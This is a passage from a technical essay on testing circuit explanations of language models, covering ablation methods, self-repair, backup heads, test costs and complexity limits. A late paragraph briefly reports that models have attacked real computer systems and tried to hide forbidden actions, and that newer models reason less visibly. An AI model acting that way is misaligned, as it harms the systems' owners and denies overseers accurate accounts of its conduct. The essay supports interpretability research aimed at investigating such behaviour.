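Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, though more often than once in 10,000 inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects recovered 95.6% of the model's average performance. It matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors, even though all three were designed to match the model's full output distribution.

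To find the missing parts, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a word position for those whose restoration would bring the errors back, and added 63 to the circuit. They then tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original, and did better than random extensions of matched size.

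The extension reproduced about 137 more errors, but agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 prompts. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 31 prompts in 26,000. The extension's effect is obvious when errors are scored separately but barely visible in an average over all prompts.

### What each test catches

The next table extends the invented example to other kinds of incomplete explanation. In the "parallel part" column, the hypothesis lists the eight stages and A but omits B. In the "cancelling pair" column, it omits a helper that always adds 1 to the score and an inhibitor that always subtracts 1. In the last column, it lists all the parts but gives one the wrong label.

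| Test | Parallel part | Silent backup | Part needed on 1 input in 10,000 | Cancelling pair | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | No | No | Hardly moves | No | No |
| 1,000 random inputs, scored one by one | No | No | 9.5% chance | No | No |
| Ten random removed sets | 2% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | No | No |
| Every set of up to two parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One greedy run on the incompleteness score | Yes | 20% chance | At least 20% chance | No | No |
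| One greedy run on the circuit's own change | 11% chance | No | No | No | No |
| Deleting the whole circuit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing | No | No | Almost never | Only if someone adds one of the pair | If the data separate the two labels |
| Adversarial masks on omitted parts | No | No | Only on such an input | Yes | No |
| Input certificate | No | No | If the region includes such an input | No | No |

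The percentages apply only to this network, and some of the test results depend on its design. Deleting the whole circuit would expose an omitted path that shared no parts with the circuit, as in the earlier example with two separate chains. In a real network, causal scrubbing would often detect a missing B, because B's random answers would compete with the right answer from A. The cancelling pair would be easier to find if the two effects cancelled only on average, since comparing individual inputs would then show a gap.

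The table doesn't cover hypotheses that have the right parts but the wrong connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its parts intact. The parts can then use connections that the hypothesis doesn't list, which makes the circuit look better than it is.

### Networks with a known circuit

To measure how often the tests catch such faults in practice, researchers need networks with a known circuit. They could then deliberately damage a correct explanation and count how often each test detects the damage, much as software engineers plant bugs to check their tests.

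The Tracr compiler produces such networks, including two of the models that Shi and colleagues tested. However, they don't look much like trained models, because most of their weights and activations are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic versions by training 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. All but one of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified circuit for indirect objects. The training has three parts:

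1. The model learns to give the right answers on ordinary inputs.
2. The researchers replace the output of a circuit part with its output on another input. The model has to change its answer in the way the known circuit predicts.
3. They do the same to a part outside the circuit. The model has to keep its answer the same.

The third part turned out to be essential. Without it, models gave the right answers but also used parts outside the intended circuit.

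Even so, the known circuit may not be the whole mechanism. The training makes the parts outside it constant only on inputs from the task, and the model may still rely on those constants. Some of these parts affected the output under zero ablation, though not under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A backup like Z could also survive this training, because it would do nothing while the circuit was intact, and replacing the output of A or B with another answer wouldn't make them silent.

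The same team says that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it can distinguish true circuits from false ones. But they used their models to evaluate methods that find circuits, not tests that check them. ACDC did better than a method that learns which parts to keep, and about as well as EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because training left the models with very small gradients. Such small gradients could also hamper a gradient-based search for counterexamples on these models.

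The Tracr circuits passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests. This is some evidence that the tests accept correct circuits, but it doesn't show how often they accept wrong ones.

Geng and colleagues came closest to that measurement when they damaged the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. They replaced between one edge and 75% of a circuit's edges with the same number of edges from outside it. They then compared each damaged circuit with the original by average KL divergence and by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on fresh inputs. The next table counts the pairs in which the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the model less often.

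| Ablation used for the KL score | Wrong preferences in 1,769 pairs | Median loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 50 (2.8%) | 0.11 percentage points |
| Mean | 84 (4.7%) | 0.41 percentage points |
| Zero | 539 (30.5%) | 7.15 percentage points |

Average faithfulness therefore ranked these pairs fairly well under resampling, and the few pairs it ranked wrongly contained nearly equal circuits. It did much worse under zero ablation. But these figures don't measure how often it would catch a false explanation, because the better circuit in each pair was the one that agreed more with the model, not necessarily the true one. A researcher testing a new hypothesis also has no correct circuit to compare it with.

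Some of the damage had almost no effect on how often a circuit agreed with the model. The largest circuit, with 587 edges, agreed on 99.93% of answers before a single swap and 99.92% on average after it. In another model, circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced still agreed with that model about 90% of the time.

Agreement with the model didn't single out the true circuit either. Geng and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the ten models and kept 25 to 30 different circuits for each, all the same size as the known one. On average, these circuits agreed with the model more often than the known circuit in nine of the ten cases and equally often in the tenth. This may be partly because the team converted the known circuits into edges by keeping every outgoing connection of each part, which turned 30 listed edges into 587 in the largest case. Many of those edges may do nothing, so some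 alternatives could differ from the known circuit only in ways that don't matter.

This experiment covered average faithfulness scores, but not searches over removed sets, causal scrubbing or certificates. No published study seems to measure how often each of these tests detects a deliberately damaged explanation.

Other recent benchmarks serve a different purpose. *MIB* (2025) compares discovery methods by how faithful their circuits are at several sizes, so it relies on a faithfulness test instead of checking whether such a test works. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds new models to InterpBench to train a system that predicts circuits. Its survey found no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

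Catch rates from small models with known circuits might not apply to language models, because a language model uses the same components for many tasks, while each InterpBench model performs only one. To measure how often tests miss a part like Z, researchers would also need models deliberately built with a backup, since removing a component from the explanation of a model without backups can't reproduce that case.

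## Deciding what a failed test shows

When a circuit and its model disagree, the circuit may be missing a part, or the test may have disturbed the network in a way that has little to do with the hypothesis. In the eight-stage network, removing heads A and B shows that the circuit omits the backup Z. In the toy model from the beginning, zero-ablating B produces a gap of 2 only because the final node relies on B's usual output of about 10.

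To tell these cases apart, a researcher can repeat the test with another ablation, check whether the test put the network into states it never reaches on its own, and check whether the failing case falls within the hypothesis's stated scope. If the failure holds up under all three checks, the proposed circuit needs to be revised and tested again.

### Repeating the test with another ablation

Miller and colleagues retested published circuits in several ways. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads and found that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Changes to the test moved that score in both directions:

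| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions listed in the hypothesis | Lower |
| Name the giver before the recipient | Higher than in the opposite order |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |

A score below 100% suggests that the circuit lacks helpful parts, while a score above 100% suggests that it lacks inhibitors. The choice between testing heads and testing connections could therefore have changed which missing parts the team looked for. The hypothesis specifies connections, so the connection test, which gave the higher score, was arguably more appropriate.

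Scores also varied between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero for those sentences.

For the docstring circuit, ablating connections gave much better results with means than with resampling. Compared with the original test, using means would have increased confidence in the circuit, while resampling would have reduced it. When the circuit could use only the word positions in its hypothesis, scores were low whether Miller and colleagues ablated heads or connections. This failure is more likely to reflect a real omission, and they infer that the circuit performs significant computation at other positions.

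A failure that disappears under another ablation can still be informative. One compiled Tracr model calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. A circuit without this connection fails under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but passes under resampling, which preserves it. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

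The same question arises for the indirect object task. Zero ablation tests for the parts of the model that predict that the next word is a name. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so it tests how the model chooses between names.

### The kindest and harshest replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways in which an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the rest of the network needs, and spoofing inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, the optimal ablation method replaces a component's output with the constant

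a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(Mₐ(x), M(x)),

where Mₐ is the model with that output fixed at a, and L measures how far its answer is from the original model's. No other replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss. A method that draws values at random has the average loss of many constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

Worst-case replacement, which Hadad and colleagues use in their patching certificates, is the other extreme. The two can be compared in the toy model, where the score is max(0, A + B − 10). Suppose A outputs 2 on all three reference inputs and B outputs 6, 10 and 14, so the full model scores 0, 2 and 6.

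| Replacement for B | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant, which is 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Random draw from the three outputs | 2.67 | 6 |
| Worst of the three outputs for each input | 5.33 | 6 |

The gap of 2 in the first row shows a real omission, because B carries information about the input that no constant can supply. The larger gaps in the other rows show the extra harm that misleading values can do. A circuit that passes with the best constant but fails in the worst case may not need information from the removed parts, but those parts can still disrupt it.

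In GPT-2 small, spoofing seems to account for much of the loss caused by the usual ablation methods. On the indirect object task, optimal ablation of a single component typically caused 33% as much loss as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looks much closer to the best available under optimal ablation, the more lenient test. Under the other ablations, an automatic method found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower.

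The best constant can hide an omission by supplying anything that stays the same on every input, such as the position information in the Tracr model. Tuning also fits the constants to particular sentences, so the final score should come from sentences that weren't used for tuning.

### States the network never reaches

Suppose two components have outputs between −1 and 1 that match on every real input. If an ablation changes one output to −1 while the other stays at 1, each value is normal but the combination never occurs on a real input. Researchers call such states off-distribution. Training didn't optimize the network's behavior in these states, so a failure there may be weak evidence about how it normally works.

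*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that some departures from normal states are harmless. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects the output under an intervention.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to see which interventions would use them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu tested distributed alignment search, which uses optimisation to find the direction in a network's activations that encodes a feature. When the planted pathways were visible as unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on a gender task depended mainly on those pathways.

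Liu studied interventions that produce the expected answer, not counterexamples, but an optimiser that searches for harmful replacement values could exploit hidden pathways in the same way. Liu's test for detecting the influence of these pathways separated genuine successes from false ones with a score of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. This range, too, applies to pathways that show up as unusual activity in individual units.

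A simpler precaution is to compare the activations during the failure with their range on ordinary inputs, then repeat the test with a milder intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, recommend changing single paths instead of whole components, holding the network's rescaling step fixed, or avoiding zero ablation.

### How networks compensate for damage

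The backup name movers are one example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters by ablating one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts.

In one 32-layer model, ablating an attention layer often made a later one push harder for the model's top answer. Late MLP blocks that normally push against the top answer also did so less. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the ablated contribution predicted 92% of the variation in the compensation. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a possible cause, can't be the general cause, because the developers trained this model without it.

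Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

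Part of the effect comes from rescaling. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before producing its output. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. For example, if the right answer's logit is 15 and everything grows by 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The same division happens on every input, so it isn't a backup in any useful sense.

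Other compensation may come from components that were already active. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has become active.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, and measured how 81 later units responded. If a unit is a backup that switches on after a loss, its response should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the units changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. Straight lines fitted to the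 responses at three of the steps also predicted the responses at two intermediate steps fairly well.

The evidence covers only one task, and the team chose units whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect object heads that the experiment could reach followed the same pattern.

### Whether an unused backup is a gap

If a component already suppresses the answer on ordinary inputs, a circuit without it is incomplete, even if the hypothesis covers only the intact model. A component that does nothing until something else fails is a harder case.

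GPT-2 small still chooses the right name without its name movers, and someone who wants to predict the effects of interventions needs to know this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a circuit for the intact model isn't enough, and that an explanation should also cover how other parts take over when some fail.

If a hypothesis is meant only to explain the model's answers on certain sentences, it can leave out a part that never affects those answers. That part might matter once other parts are removed, but the damaged model is in effect a different network, possibly in a state that no input could produce. Adding every part that might matter after some removal would also make the circuit larger without better explaining the model's normal behaviour.

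Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. The researcher should state that choice before testing, because the same failure refutes one version of the hypothesis but not the other.

The backup name movers don't clearly belong to either category. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference with the name movers in place, and 1.68 without them. Rushing and Nanda also saw backup heads copying names in ordinary text. A circuit that omits the backup heads may therefore leave out something even on normal inputs, though much less than the 1.68 figure suggests.

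### Failures outside the stated scope

Whether a failed test counts against a circuit hypothesis can depend on the hypothesis's scope. The indirect object circuit did much better when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced mixed patch sentences with matched ones, which change only the names. Failures that occur only with mixed sentences count against the hypothesis if it includes the claim that place and object are irrelevant, but they fall outside its scope if it covers only the choice between names in a given context. The severe failures that remained with matched sentences count against both versions of the hypothesis.

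Matched patch inputs share most of their words with the original, so the supposedly removed components may still carry useful information about it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* therefore classes patching with them as only partial ablation. A failure with matched inputs is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete.

Miller and colleagues give another example, a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resampling it got 0% of answers right, while guessing would get 33%. The patch sentence always named an athlete from a different sport, so the removed parts supplied a wrong answer. The original researchers were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not the whole circuit, so the result doesn't contradict their claim.

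A researcher can protect any hypothesis from refutation by narrowing its scope after every failed test. If the original hypothesis covered the failing case, the narrower version is a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

### Feeding failures back into the circuit

A researcher can use the failure itself to find the missing part. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components, S, and score every remaining component u by

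score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u from the intact model.

A silent backup scores high because removing it matters only once S is gone. The team proves that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part. The method needs two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, for a total of 284 for the 141 heads left after removing the three name movers.

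A documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The team then added the eight top-scoring heads to a circuit without backups. In the table, incompleteness is the difference between how much the circuit loses and how much the model loses when the name movers are knocked out. The last column compares the effect of knocking out the name movers and the added heads with the effect of knocking out the name movers and the documented backups.

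| Circuit | Incompleteness | KL divergence from the documented knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 | – |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 | 0 |
| With the eight heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| With the eight heads whose effect was largest after the removal | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The fourth row has the best incompleteness score, but knocking out its heads resembled the documented knockout only slightly more than knocking out random heads did. A repair can therefore achieve a good score without restoring the missing mechanism. But the documented list may be incomplete, so a difference from it doesn't prove a mistake.

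This score also covers only the one removed set that guided the choice of heads. It doesn't show how the repaired circuit would do on other sets, such as those Wang and colleagues found by greedy search.

Hadad and colleagues use this kind of feedback repeatedly in their search for blocking sets. If the smallest circuit built from the sets fails the test, their algorithm collects larger sets and builds another circuit.

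Researchers have also fed back other kinds of failure. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition against harmful replacement values, and Zhang and colleagues extended a circuit using prompts on which it failed to reproduce the model's mistakes. Nobody seems to have published work on circuit discovery that feeds back inputs from an optimised search.

### Why a repaired circuit needs new tests

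Adding parts until the known failures disappear can overfit: the changes fix those cases but not others. Suppose the 26-head circuit fails on ten of 1,000 sentences. GPT-2 small has 118 other heads, so there are 273,937 ways to add one, two or three of them. If an irrelevant addition had an independent 50% chance of fixing each failure, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of fixing all ten. About 270 irrelevant additions would then pass by luck.

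A perfect score on the original 1,000 sentences no longer supports a failure rate below 0.3%, because the researcher chose the repair to produce that score. A fresh sample of 1,000 with no failures would support that bound. If the fresh sample leads to another repair, the next test needs another fresh sample.

Test examples that only put new names in old templates may be too similar to the original examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small relied on different connections for different templates of the same grammar task. The number of possible templates is practically unlimited, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. Broader data can still help. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both on new examples, while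 a circuit found on either task alone was not.

Resampling the data during the repair can also remove components that fit only a few examples. *Certified Circuits* describes a circuit for recognising crocodiles that included neurons for birds. The method keeps only the components that survive resampling, which removed the bird neurons. Across several sets of unfamiliar images, it raised accuracy by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons.

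Fresh random samples will still miss rare failures in a repaired circuit, so the researcher also needs to repeat the adversarial search. The search needs new starting points because the repaired circuit may fail on different inputs from the old one. A correct addition can also make the fit worse, as when a circuit gains an inhibitor but still lacks the component that cancels it. The researcher therefore needs to rerun the old tests and compare the repair with random additions of the same size. Without a limit on size, the researcher could pass every test by adding the whole model.

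If the repair involves rerunning a discovery method, the new circuit may look very different from the old one without representing a new mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models and found that repeated runs on the same kind of data produced different circuits that seemed equally valid. A better way to tell whether the repair changed anything important is to run the old circuit on the new cases and the new circuit on the old ones.

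## Choosing tests by cost and by purpose

Researchers have to rerun the tests each time they repair a circuit, so the amount of compute the tests need soon matters. Most of the tests run the network many times, so researchers can compare them by counting forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input.

### The cost of each test in forward passes

The table gives the estimated compute needed to test the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences of 15 tokens. The figures come from counting the steps in each procedure, not from timing runs. They assume mean ablation with the averages already stored, and a processor that does 10 trillion useful operations per second. A pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this processor can run about 2,700 sentences per second.

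| Test | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, scored one by one | 2,000 | 1 second |
| Removing each of the seven classes | 14,000 | 5 seconds |
| Removing ten random sets | 20,000 | 7 seconds |
| Causal scrubbing, 1,000 scrubbed runs | Up to about 51,000 | 19 seconds |
| Gradient search over replacement values, 320 steps | 960,000 | 6 minutes |
| Greedy search, ten runs of ten rounds | 2 million | 12 minutes |
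| Removing every set of up to three heads | 5.9 million | 37 minutes |
| Removing every possible set | 134 billion | 1.6 years |

The figure for causal scrubbing is for a hypothesis as detailed as the one for the bracket checker, where a single run combined up to 51 inputs. Each step of the gradient search counts as three passes per sentence, because working backwards through a network to get the gradient takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards.

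Certificates don't fit this scale well, because a verifier doesn't run single inputs, but we can make a rough conversion for the photograph network that Hadad and colleagues tested. Their unverified procedure checked three images for each of 72 filters, or 216 passes, in under half a second. At that rate, the 2,971 seconds they needed for a certified circuit would allow at least 1.3 million passes, assuming similar hardware.

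For every test except certificates, running time grows roughly in proportion to network size, because each pass takes longer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the greedy search would take the same processor almost five days. Running time grows much faster for certificates, because each added neuron can double the time for each verifier query.

Some tests need more computation as the circuit grows. If the circuit had 52 heads instead of 26, testing random inputs or ten random sets of heads would take the same amount of computation, though ten sets would cover a far smaller share of the possibilities. A greedy search that tried every remaining head in every round would take about four times as much. Removing every set of up to three heads would take eight times as much, and removing every possible set would take 67 million times as much.

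In gradient search, one backward pass gives the slope for every replacement value at once, so a step takes about as much compute for 10,000 removed parts as for 100, although the search may need more steps. Causal scrubbing takes more compute as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because the compute depends on the number of paths in the interpretation.

On a model as small as GPT-2, most of these tests finish in minutes. The researcher probably spends longer preparing them, especially for causal scrubbing, which requires a precise account of what each part of the circuit does.

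### When a search beats more random draws

Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 1,000 checks. Each check removes the same set from the circuit and the model, then compares their scores. The researcher could test 1,000 random sets or do ten greedy runs of 100 checks each. If each greedy run independently has a 20% chance of finding a gap, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

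| Share of sets that reveal a gap | 1,000 random sets | Ten greedy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 | 99.96% | 89% |
| 1 in 450 | 89% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 89% |

Random draws are the better choice if more than about one set in 450 reveals a gap, and greedy search is better if such sets are rarer. In general, if a random set reveals a gap with probability *p*, and a search that costs *g* checks succeeds with probability *q*, the search is better when

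1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*g*) > *p*.

For small probabilities, this is roughly *q*/*g* > *p*.

The researcher doesn't know *p* in advance but can use the random draws to bound it. If about 1,350 draws show no gap, then by the rule of three *p* is below one in 450 with 95% confidence, and it makes sense to switch to the search.

*q* is harder to estimate. One way is to leave out a part of the circuit that is known to matter and count how often the search detects the omission. This estimate may be too high for faults that provide no signal to guide the search, such as a gap that appears only when several parts are missing at once.

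### Which questions about circuits are hard

All of these tests start with a proposed circuit, and finding the best circuit can be much harder than testing one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how this difficulty grows with the size of a multi-layer perceptron, a simple network with no attention heads. They call a question tractable if an algorithm can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

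| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most *k* parts reproduce the behaviour alone? | NP-hard |
| Can removing or patching at most *k* parts change the answer? | NP-hard |
| Does the behaviour survive the removal of every subset of a given group? | Hard in general, feasible for a small group |
| What is a quasi-minimal circuit for the behaviour? | Polynomial time |

A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

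Finding the smallest circuit can be NP-hard. Suppose a network answers "yes" only if 100 neurons in its second layer are all active, and each first-layer neuron activates some of them. The smallest circuit then needs the fewest first-layer neurons that together activate all 100, and finding them is the set cover problem.

A fast method can do very badly on the same network. Suppose one first-layer neuron activates all 100 neurons in the next layer, and another 100 first-layer neurons activate one each. A procedure that deletes parts one at a time might test the first neuron early. It would delete that neuron because the other 100 can do the same job, and it would then have to keep all of them. Removing any group of parts from the resulting circuit would break it, yet it has 100 first-layer neurons when one would be enough.

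Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. For many of these questions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of parts or a fixed factor of the optimum, and efficient randomised algorithms that are right with high probability. These results, too, depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Many questions also stay hard even when some feature of the network or circuit, such as the circuit's size, is small. A researcher can always try every circuit of a given size, but GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ possible circuits of 26 heads.

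Quasi-minimal circuits take little compute to find because they need to contain only one necessary part. The full network passes the test and the empty circuit fails it, so if a researcher deletes the parts one after another, at least one deletion must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a deletion in about eight checks for 144 heads, but the circuit just before it may still contain most of the network.

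### After the exponential time hypothesis

Some lower bounds in computer science rest on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

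In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true. One of them implied that trying every group of *k* points in a network was close to the best possible way to find *k* points that are all connected to each other. A similar bound for finding a circuit of *k* parts would now need a different justification.

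NP-hardness still holds, because it is a proven relation between problems and doesn't depend on the exponential time hypothesis. P versus NP is still open. The results about small circuits in large networks depend on another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The exponential time hypothesis implies this conjecture, so the refutation of the hypothesis removes one argument for the conjecture but doesn't disprove it.

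The new algorithm also doesn't make any circuit test faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculates that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat the method behind today's practical SAT solvers.

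Those solvers handle many large industrial SAT problems even though SAT is NP-hard, so worst-case hardness can be a poor guide to the difficulty of everyday problems. The theorems from Adolfi and colleagues likewise mean that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm finds the smallest circuit in every network, but they leave open whether trained networks are among the hard cases. Training might produce regular structure that makes the search easier, or so much redundancy that the search stays hard.

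The theorems give a reason to distrust any fast discovery method that claims to find the smallest circuit in general. Its output is a hypothesis that needs testing. Finding the smallest circuit is unlikely to be easier in the worst case for transformers, which contain MLP blocks.

### A working order

Running the fast tests first saves time, because they reject some bad hypotheses before the slow tests begin. Suppose a one-second sampling test rejects 30% of proposed circuits and a 12-minute search rejects 60%. If the rejections are independent, starting with the sampling test takes about 505 seconds per circuit on average, versus 720 seconds in the opposite order. In general, it is best to start with the test that has the lowest ratio of running time to chance of rejection and continue in increasing order.

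For most circuits, this suggests four stages:

1. **Random inputs.** Score the circuit on each of about 1,000 inputs, and compare it with random circuits of the same size. A circuit that does no better than these isn't worth testing further.
2. **Structured knockouts.** Remove each class of parts, then every single part and every pair. If the hypothesis gives the parts specific roles, this is also the time for causal scrubbing.
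3. **Search.** Run a greedy search on the incompleteness score and a gradient search over replacement values, each from several starting points. Add inputs on which the explanation itself predicts trouble.
4. **Proof.** If the search has found no counterexample, use a verifier, provided that the network is small enough or the claim concerns a small part of it.

Researchers shouldn't skip a stage just because the circuit passed the previous one, but those with a particular use in mind may want a different order. Someone who plans to switch off two heads, for example, should start by removing those two heads from both the circuit and the model.

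### How much of a model an explanation must cover

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation must be to be useful. In the 2023 written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for a very high standard, while interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued for a lower one.

The sceptics argue that an explanation accounting for 90% of GPT-4's performance might cover only basic abilities such as grammar, and leave out whatever makes the model capable enough to be dangerous, because the much weaker GPT-2 small already scores most of the way to 100% on the usual scale, where crude baselines score zero and GPT-4 scores 100%. By one rough estimate in the dialogue, explaining less than 98% would be like replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The sceptics suggested a threshold of about 99%.

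Existing explanations were far below that. The participants guessed that replacing induction heads with code that does strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss. Nanda's best example was one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words it attends to. An explanation of this head recovered 77% of its effect on general text, but a more specific version recovered only 30% to 40%.

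Nanda doubted that an explanation needs to reach 99%. He expects models to contain many crude rules that interact in messy ways, so even a good explanation would lose some performance. He also pointed out that an ablation can itself cause damage. He thinks the differences between models that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation could cover without covering everything.

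The sceptics asked why Nanda didn't take the lost performance as a sign that the explanation was wrong. Repeating the test with gentler ablations can partly answer this for a particular circuit, but it doesn't settle the general threshold. Nanda did think that one ambitious use, listing every feature of a model to show that none is deceptive, would require a much higher standard, something like 99.9%.

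All of these figures are averages, and even an average of 99.9% gives little information about the worst input. Two of the three circuits that Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested failed on harmless inputs from the original task, so they concluded that safety-critical uses need more robust circuits. Their argument is strongest when someone relies on a circuit to rule out a rare behaviour.

Worst-case agreement is a demanding standard for someone who wants a rough idea of how a model usually works. It may also be impossible to meet, since a circuit that withstood every harmful combination of values might have to include most of the model.

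### Judging explanations by their usefulness

We can also judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* favoured projects that put interpretability to practical use and compare the result with other methods. Nanda was also keen on projects that explain a real problem, such as why models can be talked out of refusing a request, and then use the explanation to change the behaviour.

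In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) changed details of prompts to find out what had caused unexpected behaviour in language models, then asked AI agents to predict the outcomes of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The experiment didn't test circuits, but it shows why comparison with a simpler method matters, since without the transcript-only agents, any correct predictions might have been credited to the tools.

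However, an explanation that is useful on one task may still be false. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread warns that a replacement for part of a model can closely match that part on familiar inputs while using a different mechanism. The two may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Like any other sample, a downstream test would reveal this only if it included such inputs.

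Two leading teams have nevertheless moved towards practical measures. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. A year later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team, which had mainly sought to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

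Lindsey attributes the shift partly to the difficulty of giving a complete account, but also to more urgent needs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The shift is therefore stronger evidence about what the team needs now than about whether complete explanations are possible.

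### Matching the tests to the use

| Use of the explanation | What the circuit has to get right | Tests to prioritise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads for further study | The parts with the largest effects | Random inputs and random comparison circuits |
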